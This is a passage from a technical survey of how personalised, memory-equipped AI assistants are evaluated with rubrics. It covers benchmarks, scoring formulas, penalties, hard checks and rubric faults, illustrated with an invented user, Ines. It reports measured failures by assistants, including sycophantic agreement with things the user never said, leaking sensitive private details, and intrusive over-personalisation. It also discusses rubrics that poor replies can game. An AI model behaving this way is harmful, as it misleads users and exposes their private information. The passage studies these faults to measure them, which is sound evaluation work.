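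All three levels are scored out of 100, but the scores aren't directly comparable. A system that gets everything wrong scores 0 on recall. On inference, the lowest possible score is 20, because each of the two ratings starts at 1. On prediction, putting the options in random order scores 50 on average.

GPT-4.1-mini, given the whole history, scored 72.6 on recall and 74.3 on inference. Zhou and colleagues take results like this as a sign that inference isn't always harder than recall. But if the inference scale is stretched to start at 0, 74.3 becomes 67.9, which is below the recall score. Even then, the two scores aren't in the same unit, because recall points are given for facts such as a correct date, and inference points for things such as covering a routine well.

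Rankings within each level are safer to compare. All four setups below use GPT-4.1-mini to write the replies:

| How the model gets the history | Recall | Inference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 72.6 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| EverMemOS | 69.4 | 72.0 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 54.0 | 58.8 | 58.4 |
| Mem0 | 46.8 | 56.0 | 59.2 |

The order is the same on recall and inference, so moving from a fixed answer to a rubric didn't change the ranking here. On prediction, the three memory systems rank in reverse order, but they are only 2.4 points apart on 182 questions about seven people, so the reversal could easily be chance.

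EverMemOS does well on ReaLMem's rubric-graded level but badly in GroupAssistBench. A likely reason is that ReaLMem's inference questions mention the topic to look up. A memory system can find the right records from the wording of "What is my usual morning routine?", much as it can for a recall question, whereas an assistant asked to "Suggest something for Friday" has to work out that an allergy matters.

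Questions at the prediction level, by contrast, require the model to apply what it knows about the user to a new choice, yet they have a fixed answer because the users ranked the options themselves. An evaluator could do the same with Ines by asking her to rank four dinners and checking whether the assistant puts them in the same order. That would test memory use without a rubric, but only for choices among dinners that someone had already listed.

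## Where the criteria of a personalised rubric come from

A rubric for the Friday dinner has to describe what would suit Ines, and an evaluator who has never met her needs evidence for each criterion. As evidence, researchers have used a user's explanation of the request, recorded facts, a profile of preferences, and past choices or writing. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Evidence | Example from Ines | Criterion it supports |
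|---|---|---|
| Her explanation of the request | "I'll only have an hour, and my oven is broken" | The dish takes under an hour and needs no oven |
| A recorded fact | "I've started eating fish" | The reply does not rule out fish |
| A preference profile | She likes plain instructions | The recipe avoids chefs' terms such as "julienne" |
| Past choices | She picks the one-pan dish whenever the assistant offers several | The reply includes a one-pan dish |

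### The user's own explanation

People who post on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, write a short question as a title and then a longer description of what they want to know. Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *LaMP-QA*, turned these posts into a test by showing models the title and hiding the description. They built the test set in four steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro removed factual questions, whose answers don't depend on who is asking.
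2. It then removed questions whose descriptions didn't specify what a good answer should cover.
3. For each remaining question, it listed the aspects the asker wanted covered, with evidence from the description.
4. The researchers used the asker's earlier posts as the user history.

This left 2,830 test questions. A judge model gives a reply 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it addresses each aspect. The score is the average across aspects, divided by 2. Suppose Ines had posted "What should I cook on Friday?" and explained that she had an hour, a broken oven and a sister to feed. A reply that earned 2, 1 and 0 points on those three aspects would average 1 point, for a score of 0.5.

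Annotators compared the aspects extracted for 100 questions with the descriptions people wrote, and rated the aspects 4.9 out of 5 on average. This shows that the model extracted what people wrote, but not whether they wrote down everything they wanted.

Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that askers don't always state everything they need, because some are unsure what they expect and others leave something out without noticing. Responses therefore earn credit for covering stated needs and lose none for missing unstated ones. Ines might well not mention her allergy, because she has lived with it for years and has already told the assistant about it. A recipe for noodles in peanut sauce, cooked for two on the hob in twenty minutes, could then get full marks under a rubric drawn only from her explanation.

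To check whether the histories were useful, the researchers also gave models the history of a randomly chosen user:

| Model | No history | Another user's history | The asker's own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 |

Scores were 19–30% lower with another user's history than with the asker's own. For Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, this is weak evidence that the right history helps, because nearly all of the difference comes from the wrong history lowering scores. Their scores with the asker's history were barely higher than with no history, and slightly lower on questions about lifestyle and personal development. In APeB, by contrast, another user's history did little harm.

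The paper's headline figure is larger, an improvement of up to 62% over a mismatched history. But the two systems compared differ in more than their history, because the one with the right history also had a second model trained to predict the aspects.

A low score can also mean that no assistant could have known what the user wanted. For example, Ines's old messages wouldn't show that her oven broke yesterday. When Salemi and Zamani gave a model the hidden aspects, its scores rose by at least half, so much of the shortfall came from not knowing what to cover.

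*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, labels each personal criterion in its rubrics as something the agent could infer from the user's history or something it could learn only by asking. An evaluator can then tell whether the agent failed to use the history or failed to ask a question.

### Recorded facts

An evaluator can also write criteria from messages already on record and link each criterion to the message it is based on, as in GroupAssistBench. If someone questions the criterion about fish in Ines's rubric, the evaluator can find her message from the spring and check its date.

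But a long history contains thousands of facts, and most are irrelevant to a request about dinner. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) selects the relevant ones by starting from a generic reply. A model first answers the request without seeing any of the user's records. It then assesses whether records about the user's clothing, food, housing or travel could improve that answer. The researchers find or generate records that would help, and a model turns them into key points for the rubric.

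LUNAR has 300 requests from 150 synthetic users, each with 12 weeks of app records modelled on real ones. In one example, a user asks for boarding advice at 06:42. The rubric has six key points, including these:

| Record | Key point |
|---|---|
| A flight at 08:35 | Check in and go through security now |
| Sunscreen spray bought at the airport that morning | Check the container against the 100 ml limit |
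| A family room at a hotel with a children's theme | Bring the child's identification and plan for a pushchair |

An evaluator can trace all three key points to a record, but the one about the child depends on a guess. The user booked a family room, but that doesn't mean a child is travelling, since the hotel may have had no other rooms left. A link to the record makes such guesses easier to spot, but someone still has to check the reasoning as well as the record.

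A reply can also fit the record by luck, for example if an assistant that knows nothing about Ines suggests baked trout. *PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives two scores. Alignment measures whether the advice is consistent with the user's history, and grounding measures whether it has explicit support in the evidence. Yu, Koh and colleagues wrote 400 requests for 100 synthetic users, marked the conversations needed to answer each one, and had people check them all.

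On requests about past events, GPT-5-mini performed as follows:

| What the model received | Alignment, out of 100 | Grounding, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 41 | 0 |
| The relevant conversations | 84 | 39 |
| A summary of the relevant evidence | 99 | 97 |

An evaluator using alignment alone would have credited the model with some knowledge of users it had never encountered. Grounding can give too little credit because, like the count of used facts in GroupAssistBench, it can miss a fact that shapes a reply without being stated.

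PRAGMA's evidence is also less precise than GroupAssistBench's. It identifies the relevant conversation but not the sentence, so anyone checking a criterion has to read the conversation to find the fact.

### A preference profile

Some preferences are about how the assistant should explain something. In *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) used language models to invent 100 people with different jobs, hobbies and personalities. For each person and problem, a model chose which attributes of an explanation would matter, such as its terminology or use of diagrams, and gave each attribute a preferred value and an importance from 1 to 5. The preferences were specific to each problem because they can change with the situation. For example, a medical student may want technical terms while revising but plain language in an emergency.

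A model then wrote one criterion per attribute, with descriptions of the score levels to fit that person. For someone who prefers simple terminology, they are roughly as follows:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Highly technical jargon that makes the explanation inaccessible |
| 3 | Mostly accessible language, with some unnecessary technical terms |
| 5 | Plain language throughout |

A rubric for someone who prefers technical precision would have different score descriptions, so the same reply could score 5 for one user and 1 for another. The judge model matches the reply to a description, without needing to work out what "appropriate terminology" means for each user.

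The overall score is a weighted average:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here g is the score on a criterion and w is its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. One of the invented people is a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi who needs help with a percentages problem. Her rubric has 23 criteria with a total importance of 92. Step-by-step structure has an importance of 5, so its weight is 5/92, or about 0.054. Gardening analogies have an importance of 4, and references to Vietnamese culture have an importance of 1. An ordinary, correct solution scored 5 for structure and 1 each for gardening analogies and cultural references, and its overall score was 2.82.

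A character who grows herbs on her balcony may not want gardening analogies in a percentages problem. A model came up with that preference, and there is no real person to ask. If the profile is wrong, the rubric will reward the wrong replies, however carefully the model has written the levels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not capture how real people express preferences. The choice of attributes was also uncertain. When three people judged which ones were relevant to 20 problems, their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.46.

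A preference score also doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. Li and colleagues measured accuracy separately and found that it fell from 65.2% to 61.8% across 21 models, all now old, when the models received the full profile. Asking users about their preferences didn't reliably improve personalisation. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, replies written after asking matched the user's preferences less well than replies with no attempt to personalise.

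LUNAR also uses scores from 1 to 5, but its levels are the same for every user. They describe what the reply does with personal information:

| Score | What the reply does | Invented reply to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is wrong, irrelevant or harmful | "Try noodles in peanut sauce." |
| 2 | Gives generic advice | "Pasta is always popular." |
| 3 | Mentions personal information, but the advice stays generic | "I see your sister is coming on Friday. Pasta is always popular." |
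| 4 | Draws an inference that changes the advice | "You eat fish now, so how about baked trout?" |
| 5 | Combines several pieces of information to work out an unstated need | "Bake trout for two in olive oil, because some blended oils contain peanut." |

The judge model uses a "swap test" to separate a 3 from a 4 for depth of personalisation. It checks whether the advice would still hold if the personal information belonged to someone else. If so, the reply gets no more than 3. LUNAR gives a separate score for how well the reply covers the key points.

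The swap test catches replies that merely repeat a user's details, but it can undervalue a good reply that doesn't state its reasoning. Suppose the assistant considers Ines's diet and allergy, then suggests mushroom risotto without explaining why. The dish suits her, but it would also suit many other people, and the judge is instructed to count only what the reply states, so the reply would probably get a 2.

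These levels could therefore encourage an assistant to display what it knows about the user. Zhang and colleagues rated intrusiveness separately in LUNAR and found that models with higher personalisation scores tended to be more intrusive. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest personalisation score with full records, 3.90, but fell on the intrusive side of the scale's midpoint. Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.83 and fell on the less intrusive side, so an assistant can personalise well without being intrusive.

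### Past choices and past writing

People's choices can reveal preferences that they would never think to write down. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can accept one answer while other members give more votes to another. *CoPA* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected such cases from 15,963 users and had a model suggest why each user made their choice. Models then condensed these reasons into six factors, including whether the reply's level of complexity suits the user and whether the reply fits with what the user already knows.

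A model uses each user's 50 most recent interactions to build a profile of their preferences on the six factors. A judge model then scores new replies from 0 to 2 on each factor. For Ines, the complexity factor might become "The recipe has few steps and needs one pan".

Su and colleagues tested whether profiles built from earlier posts could identify the answer a user later accepted. The accepted answer scored higher than the most popular one in 51–55% of cases, depending on the subject, and the two tied in 18–26%. A judge model that gave each answer an overall score, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, did much worse, scoring the accepted answer higher in less than 32% of cases and tying the two in more than 55%.

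The users' choices were real, but a model generated the reasons for them afterwards. Some of the choices may not reflect personal taste. About 73% of the accepted answers appeared at the same time as the most popular answer or later. That makes it unlikely that most users simply accepted the first answer they saw, but it also means many of the popular answers had longer to collect votes.

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learn criteria from texts that users wrote. Their method, PARL, follows three design principles: the criteria should represent the range of preferences in a user's history, hold across that history and not just in one text, and distinguish the user's own writing from good imitations.

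A model reads several of the user's texts and proposes criteria, each about a single trait. For a book reviewer, one criterion might be "The review names a type of reader who would enjoy the book". A judge model checks each criterion against all of those texts and discards criteria that too few texts meet. The strictest setting keeps only criteria that every text meets.

To train the model that writes the criteria, Qiu and colleagues hold back a recent text by the user and have other models produce their own versions of it. The reward depends on how far the user's text outscores each imitation:

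Γ = the product, over all imitations, of σ(κ × (S_user − S_imitation))

S is a text's average score on the rubric. The function σ converts the gap into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and κ controls how sharply that number changes with the gap. If three imitations all tie with the user's text, Γ is 0.5³ = 0.125. Γ approaches 1 only when the user's text clearly beats every imitation, so the model learns to write criteria that imitations fail. A version called PARL-A also multiplies the reward by the score of the user's text, and PARL-B omits this step.

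In the results, a text passes only if it meets every criterion in the user's rubric. The table shows how much more often users' own texts passed than those of the best imitator, in percentage points:

| Who wrote the rubrics | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, untrained | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained with PARL-A | +2.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 |
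| Qwen3 8B, trained with PARL-B | +0.3 | +3.6 | +5.4 |

Training made a small model better at writing personalised rubrics than an untrained model almost thirty times its size. The untrained models followed a fixed prompt but still wrote a separate rubric for each user, so these results don't show how PARL compares with using one fixed rubric for everybody.

Most of the leads are small because the best imitators had been trained on users' writing. The rubrics separate users' texts from generic ones much more clearly. 83% of users' own headlines passed PARL-A's rubrics, compared with 33% of headlines from a model without the users' history. With the untrained 235B model's rubrics, the figures were 77% and 64%.

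The contrast with imitations was essential. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model only for criteria that the user's own text met, it learned to write criteria that almost any text would meet. Every user's Amazon review passed, but so did at least 99.8% of the imitations.

PARL measures whether a text resembles the user's own writing. This is reasonable for an assistant that drafts reviews or posts for the user, but less suitable for one that gives advice, because Ines may write terse messages and still want a detailed recipe.

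Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a lot of history and treats preferences as fixed. If Ines had been writing down recipes for years, the strictest setting would discard any criterion that only her recent fish recipes met.

### One rubric for every request, or a new one each time

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) uses a distinction from education research between general rubrics, which work for many tasks, and task-specific ones. A general rubric makes scores easier to compare, while a specific one can fit the user and the request more closely.

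Suppose an assistant averages 60% on rubrics written for Ines and 90% on rubrics written for another user. The assistant may be serving Ines worse, or her rubrics may be harder. A shared criterion such as "The reply respects the user's dietary needs" would make the comparison fairer, but the grader would have to work out what those needs are.

Request-specific rubrics still allow a fair comparison between two assistants, provided that both answer the same requests and are graded on the same criteria. *CriticGen* (2026) instead writes a different rubric for each answer to the same question. This may produce useful feedback on an answer, but scores from different rubrics can't reliably rank two answers.

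*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared different users' rubrics for the same tasks, and counted a criterion as shared if more than 60% of the other users' rubrics covered it. On average, 68% of a user's criteria for writing and 71% for data visualisation were shared. A shared rubric would miss the remaining 30% or so, which could include the most important criteria. For example, only one of the five lines in Ines's rubric is about peanuts, but a response that fails it could put her in hospital.

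Writing a new rubric for each request also doesn't guarantee a better fit. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) examined criteria that models had written for individual medical cases. One model, which had no reference material, repeated some criteria word for word across many cases, including "Uses clear and concise language". Rubrics like these make scores somewhat less comparable across requests while fitting each request little better than a shared rubric would.

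Several tests use something in between:

- PRAGMA has eight rubrics, one for alignment and one for grounding for each of four types of request.
- CoPA scores everyone on the same six factors but describes each user's preferences separately.
- *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors for students with challenging behaviour, has rubrics for each category of student. The criteria describe alternative approaches, so a reply succeeds if it meets any one of them.
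- *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, scores each reply on both a request-specific rubric and a general quality rubric.

An evaluator could also combine the two kinds for Ines. The hard check could be worded the same for every user, "No suggested dish contains anything the user is allergic to", with "peanuts" filled in from her record. That would make allergy failures comparable across users. The lines about fish and her sister could stay specific to Friday's dinner.

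## Penalties, weights and the final score

If a rubric lists only what a reply should contain, a reply that contains all of it gets full marks, whatever else it says. Suppose Ines's rubric had only its first three lines, which ask for a specific dish, no meat and a meal for two. Each of these invented replies would get full marks:

- "Make lentil curry for two, since you don't eat fish." Ines has eaten fish since the spring.
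- "Bake trout for two. It's cheap, which should help with your debts." Her sister might be looking at the screen.
- "Bake trout for two, to celebrate your new running shoes." The shoes have nothing to do with dinner.

Mentioning the debts or the shoes is over-personalisation, the use of personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive, flattering or intrusive. According to *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), a study of privacy in memory systems, existing memory tests rarely distinguish appropriate personalisation from needless use of private facts.

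### Measuring over-personalisation

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, released a test in January 2026 that looks only for over-personalisation. It covers three kinds:

| Kind | What the reply does | Example of a question that invites it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for | A software engineer asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew |
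| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance | A user asks if the assistant remembers hearing about a year in Germany, which the user never mentioned |
| Repetition | Gives much the same personalised reply to different questions | A user asks several different questions about working from home |

Twenty speakers from long conversations in LoCoMo, an existing test of recall, serve as the assistant's users. Language models wrote questions for each user, and 1,700 remained after people reviewed them. A judge model scores replies for irrelevance and sycophancy from 0 to 1, where 1 means no over-personalisation. The repetition score is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between replies to related questions, which software measures.

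Hu, Long and colleagues tested six models, all now old, with and without memory. Adding a memory method lowered a model's overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1% relative to its score without memory. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 out of 100 without memory and 40.5 with a memory system called MemU, a fall of 42.6 points, or 51.3%.

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system MemOS had the best recall but was worse than a simple search over past conversations at avoiding over-personalisation. MemOS scored 77.9 on LoCoMo's recall questions, and the simple search scored 48.7. On avoiding over-personalisation, MemOS scored 41.9 and the simple search scored 56.0.

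The drops don't show how often over-personalisation happens in everyday use, because the test includes only questions to which a system with memory had already replied inappropriately. Reviewers compared a reply written with memory to one written without it, and kept a question only if the reply with memory was inappropriate by comparison.

The comparison also favours models without memory, because they have no personal details to misuse. GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 on questions unrelated to the user's interests, but it would have no personal details to draw on when planning Ines's dinner. Graders therefore need to test usefulness as well as restraint. Hu, Long and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model replied. Over-personalisation scores improved by up to 20.0%, but some of the most effective methods also lowered recall scores, by up to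 8.5%.

Restraint doesn't always make replies less useful, though. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped stored facts by area of life instead of giving models one long list. Across seven models, their best version reduced the leakage of facts into unrelated requests by 8.8% on average, and the replies remained just as useful.

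### Checking for use and misuse together

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, published in August 2026, put both concerns into one set of checks. Their test follows 200 synthetic users across social media, a chatbot and a calendar. The researchers built these users from pooled records of real social media activity. There are eight shared checks, and each task uses only the ones that suit it:

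| Check | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Uses the relevant preferences | Score from a judge model |
| Personalises only as much as the situation calls for | Score from a judge model |
| Treats friends, strangers and groups appropriately | Score from a judge model |
| Sounds like the user when writing for the user | Score from a judge model |
| Avoids topics the user has rejected | Hard check |
| Keeps sensitive information private unless the task clearly needs it | Hard check |
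| Avoids preferences that have expired or changed | Hard check |
| Avoids heavy-handed phrases such as "I know you like X" | Hard check |

Recent models often fail the hard checks. In one task, 51.4% of GPT-5.5's replies relied on an expired preference when it used the memory system Mem0, compared with 25.7% when it used a written profile of the user. In another task, the user had recently been through something sensitive, such as a bereavement, and asked about a different topic. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of its replies when it had the whole history, compared with 6.5% when it had a written profile.

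Giving a model a profile instead of the full history doesn't always reduce over-personalisation. On three tasks that test for it, the switch raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 57.0% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4% to 71.0%.

Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a fault. GroupAssistBench gives credit only for facts that a reply states, so it would award points to "I know you like one-pan dishes, so try this trout." The same reply would fail the last check in the table.

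### Calculating the score

Most rubrics combine the verdicts in a formula like this:

score = (points for criteria met − penalties incurred) / total positive points

The denominator includes every positive criterion, whether or not the reply met it, and leaves out the penalties. A reply that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores 1.

In GroupAssistBench, Hu and colleagues give positive criteria weights of 1 to 3. The most important remembered fact is worth 3, other needed facts and essential parts of the task are worth 2, and optional improvements are worth 1. Penalties run from −1 to −3:

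| Fault | Complaints | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a member's current situation | 23 | −3 |
| Distorting a remembered fact | 24 | −2 |
| Breaking an explicit agreement or a member's constraint | 21 | −2 |
| Relying on an outdated value | 12 | −2 |
| Contradicting a settled plan | 17 | −1 |

The complaints are 97 messages in which group members corrected the assistant. The researchers based the weights roughly on how common each fault was, which is a reasonable start, but frequency is a poor guide to harm. Putting peanuts in an allergic person's dinner, even very rarely, would be worse than repeatedly getting a departure time slightly wrong.

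In this example of the formula, the first three lines of Ines's rubric have weights of 3, 2 and 1, so the positive points total 6. The example leaves out the line about treating her as a vegetarian and replaces the hard check on peanuts with a penalty of 3.

"Make tofu noodles in peanut sauce for two" names a dish, contains no meat and serves two, so it earns all 6 points, but it also loses 3. Its score is (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5. "Roast chicken is always popular" names a dish, but the dish contains meat and the suggestion isn't for two people. It earns 3 points and loses none, so its score is also 3 / 6 = 0.5.

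The two replies get the same score, although one is only unhelpful and the other is dangerous. This happens because the formula lets points gained for good planning make up for points lost for the peanuts.

A larger penalty would separate them. With a penalty of 6, the noodles would score 0. But unless the evaluator adjusts the penalty, the same fault lowers the score less when the rubric is longer. A penalty of 3 takes 0.5 off the score when the positive points total 6, and only 0.25 when they total 12.

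Scores can also fall below zero. A reply that included peanuts and met none of the positive criteria would score (0 − 3) / 6 = −0.5. Rao and Callison-Burch's software raises negative scores to 0, as does *GAPS* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI systems. This stops a very bad reply from cancelling out a good one in the average, but it also means that a useless reply and a dangerous one can both score 0.

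A rubric with only penalties needs a different formula, because its positive points total zero. Rao and Callison-Burch's software starts each reply graded on such a rubric at 1 and subtracts the share of possible penalty points that the reply incurs. If the possible penalties are 3 points and 1 point, a reply that incurs only the smaller one scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

### "Contains peanuts" or "contains no peanuts"

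An evaluator could instead reward replies for leaving peanuts out. "Contains no peanuts" would then be a positive criterion worth 3, and the total would rise from 6 to 9. The verdicts on each reply stay the same, but most of the scores change:

| Reply | "Contains peanuts" as a penalty | "Contains no peanuts" as a positive criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Bake trout for two." | 6 / 6 = 1 | 9 / 9 = 1 |
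| "Make tofu noodles in peanut sauce for two." | (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5 | 6 / 9 = 0.67 |
| "Roast chicken is always popular." | 3 / 6 = 0.5 | 6 / 9 = 0.67 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0 / 6 = 0 | 3 / 9 = 0.33 |

The refusal gets a third of the marks in the right-hand column because it contains no peanuts. A rubric with many criteria that only require leaving something out can give a high score to a reply that does almost nothing. Models without memory do so well on OP-Bench for the same reason, since every score there rewards the absence of a fault.

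For a single request, the choice of wording doesn't change which reply scores higher, as long as negative scores stay negative. In this example, the right-hand score is always (6 × the left-hand score + 3) / 9. The choice affects averages because the right-hand wording makes scores higher and closer together, so an assistant could appear to improve only because someone had reworded the penalties.

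### Hard checks and what they cost

A hard check breaks the tie between the noodles and the roast chicken. The noodles fail it and score 0, while the roast chicken still scores 0.5.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a test of long conversations in Chinese, uses hard checks for such mistakes. In one conversation, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for ten flowers that are easy to keep at home. Lilies are toxic to cats, so a reply that recommends them scores 0, even if its other suggestions are excellent.

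Not every task uses a hard check. In some tasks, the model has to follow dozens of instructions, and a hard check would give a reply with one mistake the same score as a reply with twenty. The evaluator would then lose most of the information about which model did better.

Other tests combine hard checks with something milder:

- *GAPS* subtracts points for lesser errors and sets the score to 0 for a critical one.
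- *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, has "gates" that set the score to 0 and "blockers" that cap it, for example at 0.60.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which uses rubrics to train models, gives no reward if a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Optional extras can't make up for a missing essential.

A cap would suit the line about treating Ines as a vegetarian. A good lentil curry based on her old diet could not get a top score, but it would still score higher than a refusal. A cap of 0.60 would be far too lenient for a dish with peanuts, because the noodles would score higher than the roast chicken.

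The main drawback of a hard check is that one mistaken verdict fails the whole reply. This could be a serious problem, judging by Hu and colleagues' comparison of their judge model with three people, which included 321 verdicts on penalty criteria across 180 replies. The judge found every fault that a majority of the people found, but the majority confirmed only 48% of the faults it reported. That is about 14 real faults and 15 false alarms.

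Few replies had any of these faults, so even a low rate of false alarms produced as many false alarms as correct reports. With ordinary penalties, each false alarm lowered a reply's score by 1 to 3 points. If the penalties had been hard checks, up to 15 acceptable replies would have scored 0.

The risk of failing a faultless reply grows with the number of hard checks. Suppose a grader wrongly reports a fault 2% of the time on each check, and its mistakes are independent. It would then fail 2% of faultless replies with one hard check and nearly 10% with five.

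Evaluators can reduce this problem in two ways. If a judge rarely misses a fault but often reports one that isn't there, a person can review only the replies that fail. Evaluators can also choose hard checks that need little judgement. One hard check in ExpertCrowd-SWE is whether the project's own tests still pass, which a program can determine. "No suggested dish contains peanuts" is nearly as easy to check if the reply lists the ingredients. PersonaMem-v3's check on private information is harder to apply, because the grader has to decide whether the task clearly needed that information.

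### What an average of 0.45 means

If an assistant gets 45% of factual questions right, 45 of every 100 replies were correct. An average rubric score of 0.45 means that replies earned, on average, 45% of the available points after penalties. It doesn't show how many replies were good. All of these results for 100 requests have the same average:

| Scores | Average | Replies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
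| All 100 replies score 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 45 replies score 1 and 55 score 0 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 63 replies score 1, one scores 0 and 36 score −0.5 | 0.45 | 63 |

The first assistant is mediocre every time. The last is usually excellent, but more than a third of its replies contain something bad enough to bring their score below zero. Someone choosing an assistant for Ines would want to know which of the two they were getting.

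The average also depends on how the evaluator combines scores from different requests. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research agents on everyday and work tasks, scores each task separately and then averages the scores, so every task counts equally. Suppose one reply earns 3 of 6 points and another earns 18 of 20. The average score is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70. Adding up all the points first would give 21 / 26, or about 0.81, because the 20-point rubric would count for more.

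Easy criteria raise the average too. If Ines's rubric had an extra criterion worth 3 points for replying in the right language, the roast chicken reply would score 0.67 instead of 0.5 without being any better. A strict judge lowers the average, as it did on the 180 GroupAssistBench replies that people also graded, where the average score was 0.13 lower with the judge's verdicts than with those of the human majority.

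The share of replies that meet every requirement is a closer equivalent to the percentage of correct answers. Ye and colleagues report this figure alongside the weighted average, because a single wrong amount or forgotten safety requirement can make a reply unusable without correction. GPT-5.5, the best of the 22 setups they tested, met every requirement in 41.1% of its replies.

This figure depends heavily on rubric length. Hy-MultiTurn's tasks have between 3 and 176 requirements, with an average of about 30. If a model had a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would fully pass 77% of tasks with 5 requirements but only 21% of tasks with 30.

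Some evaluators score each quality separately instead of combining the scores. *AlpsBench* scores five abilities, including applying known facts about the user and responding with appropriate emotion. Hu and colleagues note that adding memory to a model raised its score for using personal facts from 0.41 to 0.72 but lowered its score for emotional appropriateness. A single average could have shown only an improvement.

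## Faults in rubrics and how they are found

No scoring formula can make up for a bad list of criteria. If the rubric for Ines's dinner has no criterion about peanuts, changing the weights won't lower the score of a response that suggests noodles in peanut sauce.

### Eight common faults

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists faults found in 85 real rubrics for tasks such as coding, creative writing and research. Three experts reviewed the rubrics in four batches, revising the list after each, until they found no new kinds of fault. The examples in the last column are invented.

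| Fault | What is wrong | Example from a rubric for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A term depends on the grader's taste, and nothing defines it | "The dinner is appealing" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion makes several demands and gives no partial credit | "The dish is quick, cheap, meat-free and big enough for two" |
| Ungrounded | The grader has to check a fact but has nothing to check it against | "The dish fits Ines's diet", with no record of her diet |
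| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion grades the wrong thing, or demands more than the request does | "The reply suggests baked trout" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the request needs | Nothing about peanuts |
| Hackable | A poor reply can easily get top marks | Most points are for mentioning facts about Ines |
| Low signal | Good and bad replies score about the same | Every criterion is as easy as "The reply names a food" |
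| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Contains no meat" and "Suits someone who avoids meat" |

In a final round, the experts agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. They agreed most on low signal (0.86) and least on non-atomic criteria (0.54).

A later version of RIFT adds badly chosen weights to its list of faults, such as 5 points for naming a dish and 1 for leaving out peanuts. To look for this fault, a panel of five rated how necessary each criterion was in 60 human-written rubrics. The ratings could be compared with the weights in 48 of the rubrics, and in 10 of those, the less necessary criteria tended to carry more points.

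### An audit of medical benchmarks

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) audited three medical benchmarks for the original eight faults. The main one, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 checked each criterion separately for the first four faults in the table above, then checked the whole rubric for each conversation for the other four. Dixit and Hosseini also ran the audit with other judge models and recorded the faults that most of the five judges reported.

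| Fault | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by most of the five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% of rubrics | 89.1% |

These rates are rough estimates because no person checked the labels and the judges often disagreed about which criteria were faulty. Their average kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault. One judge found low signal in 12.4% of rubrics and another found it in 89.7%. The rate of missing criteria may be very high partly because it is easy to think of one more thing a rubric could include.

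Dixit and Hosseini have stronger evidence about non-atomic criteria, because they measured how these affect scores. Some criteria award their points if a reply does "at least one of the following", and others only if it does "all of the following". Suppose one of Ines's criteria is worth 3 points and lists a cooking time, ingredients and steps. Splitting it gives three criteria worth 1 point each:

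| Original wording | What the reply includes | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three | Only the ingredients | 3 | 1 |
| All of the three | The ingredients and the steps | 0 | 2 |

The researchers split such criteria automatically and had the same judge grade the same replies again. In the conversations affected, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered average scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by about 19. Stricter grading alone can't explain these results, because it would have lowered scores in both cases.

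Splitting every such criterion changed the overall scores of six models much less, lowering them by 0.6 to 2.9 points and leaving the models in the same order. On MentalHealthBench, scores mostly rose, because over half of the "at least one" criteria there are penalties. When a penalty is split, a reply with only one of the listed faults loses fewer points.

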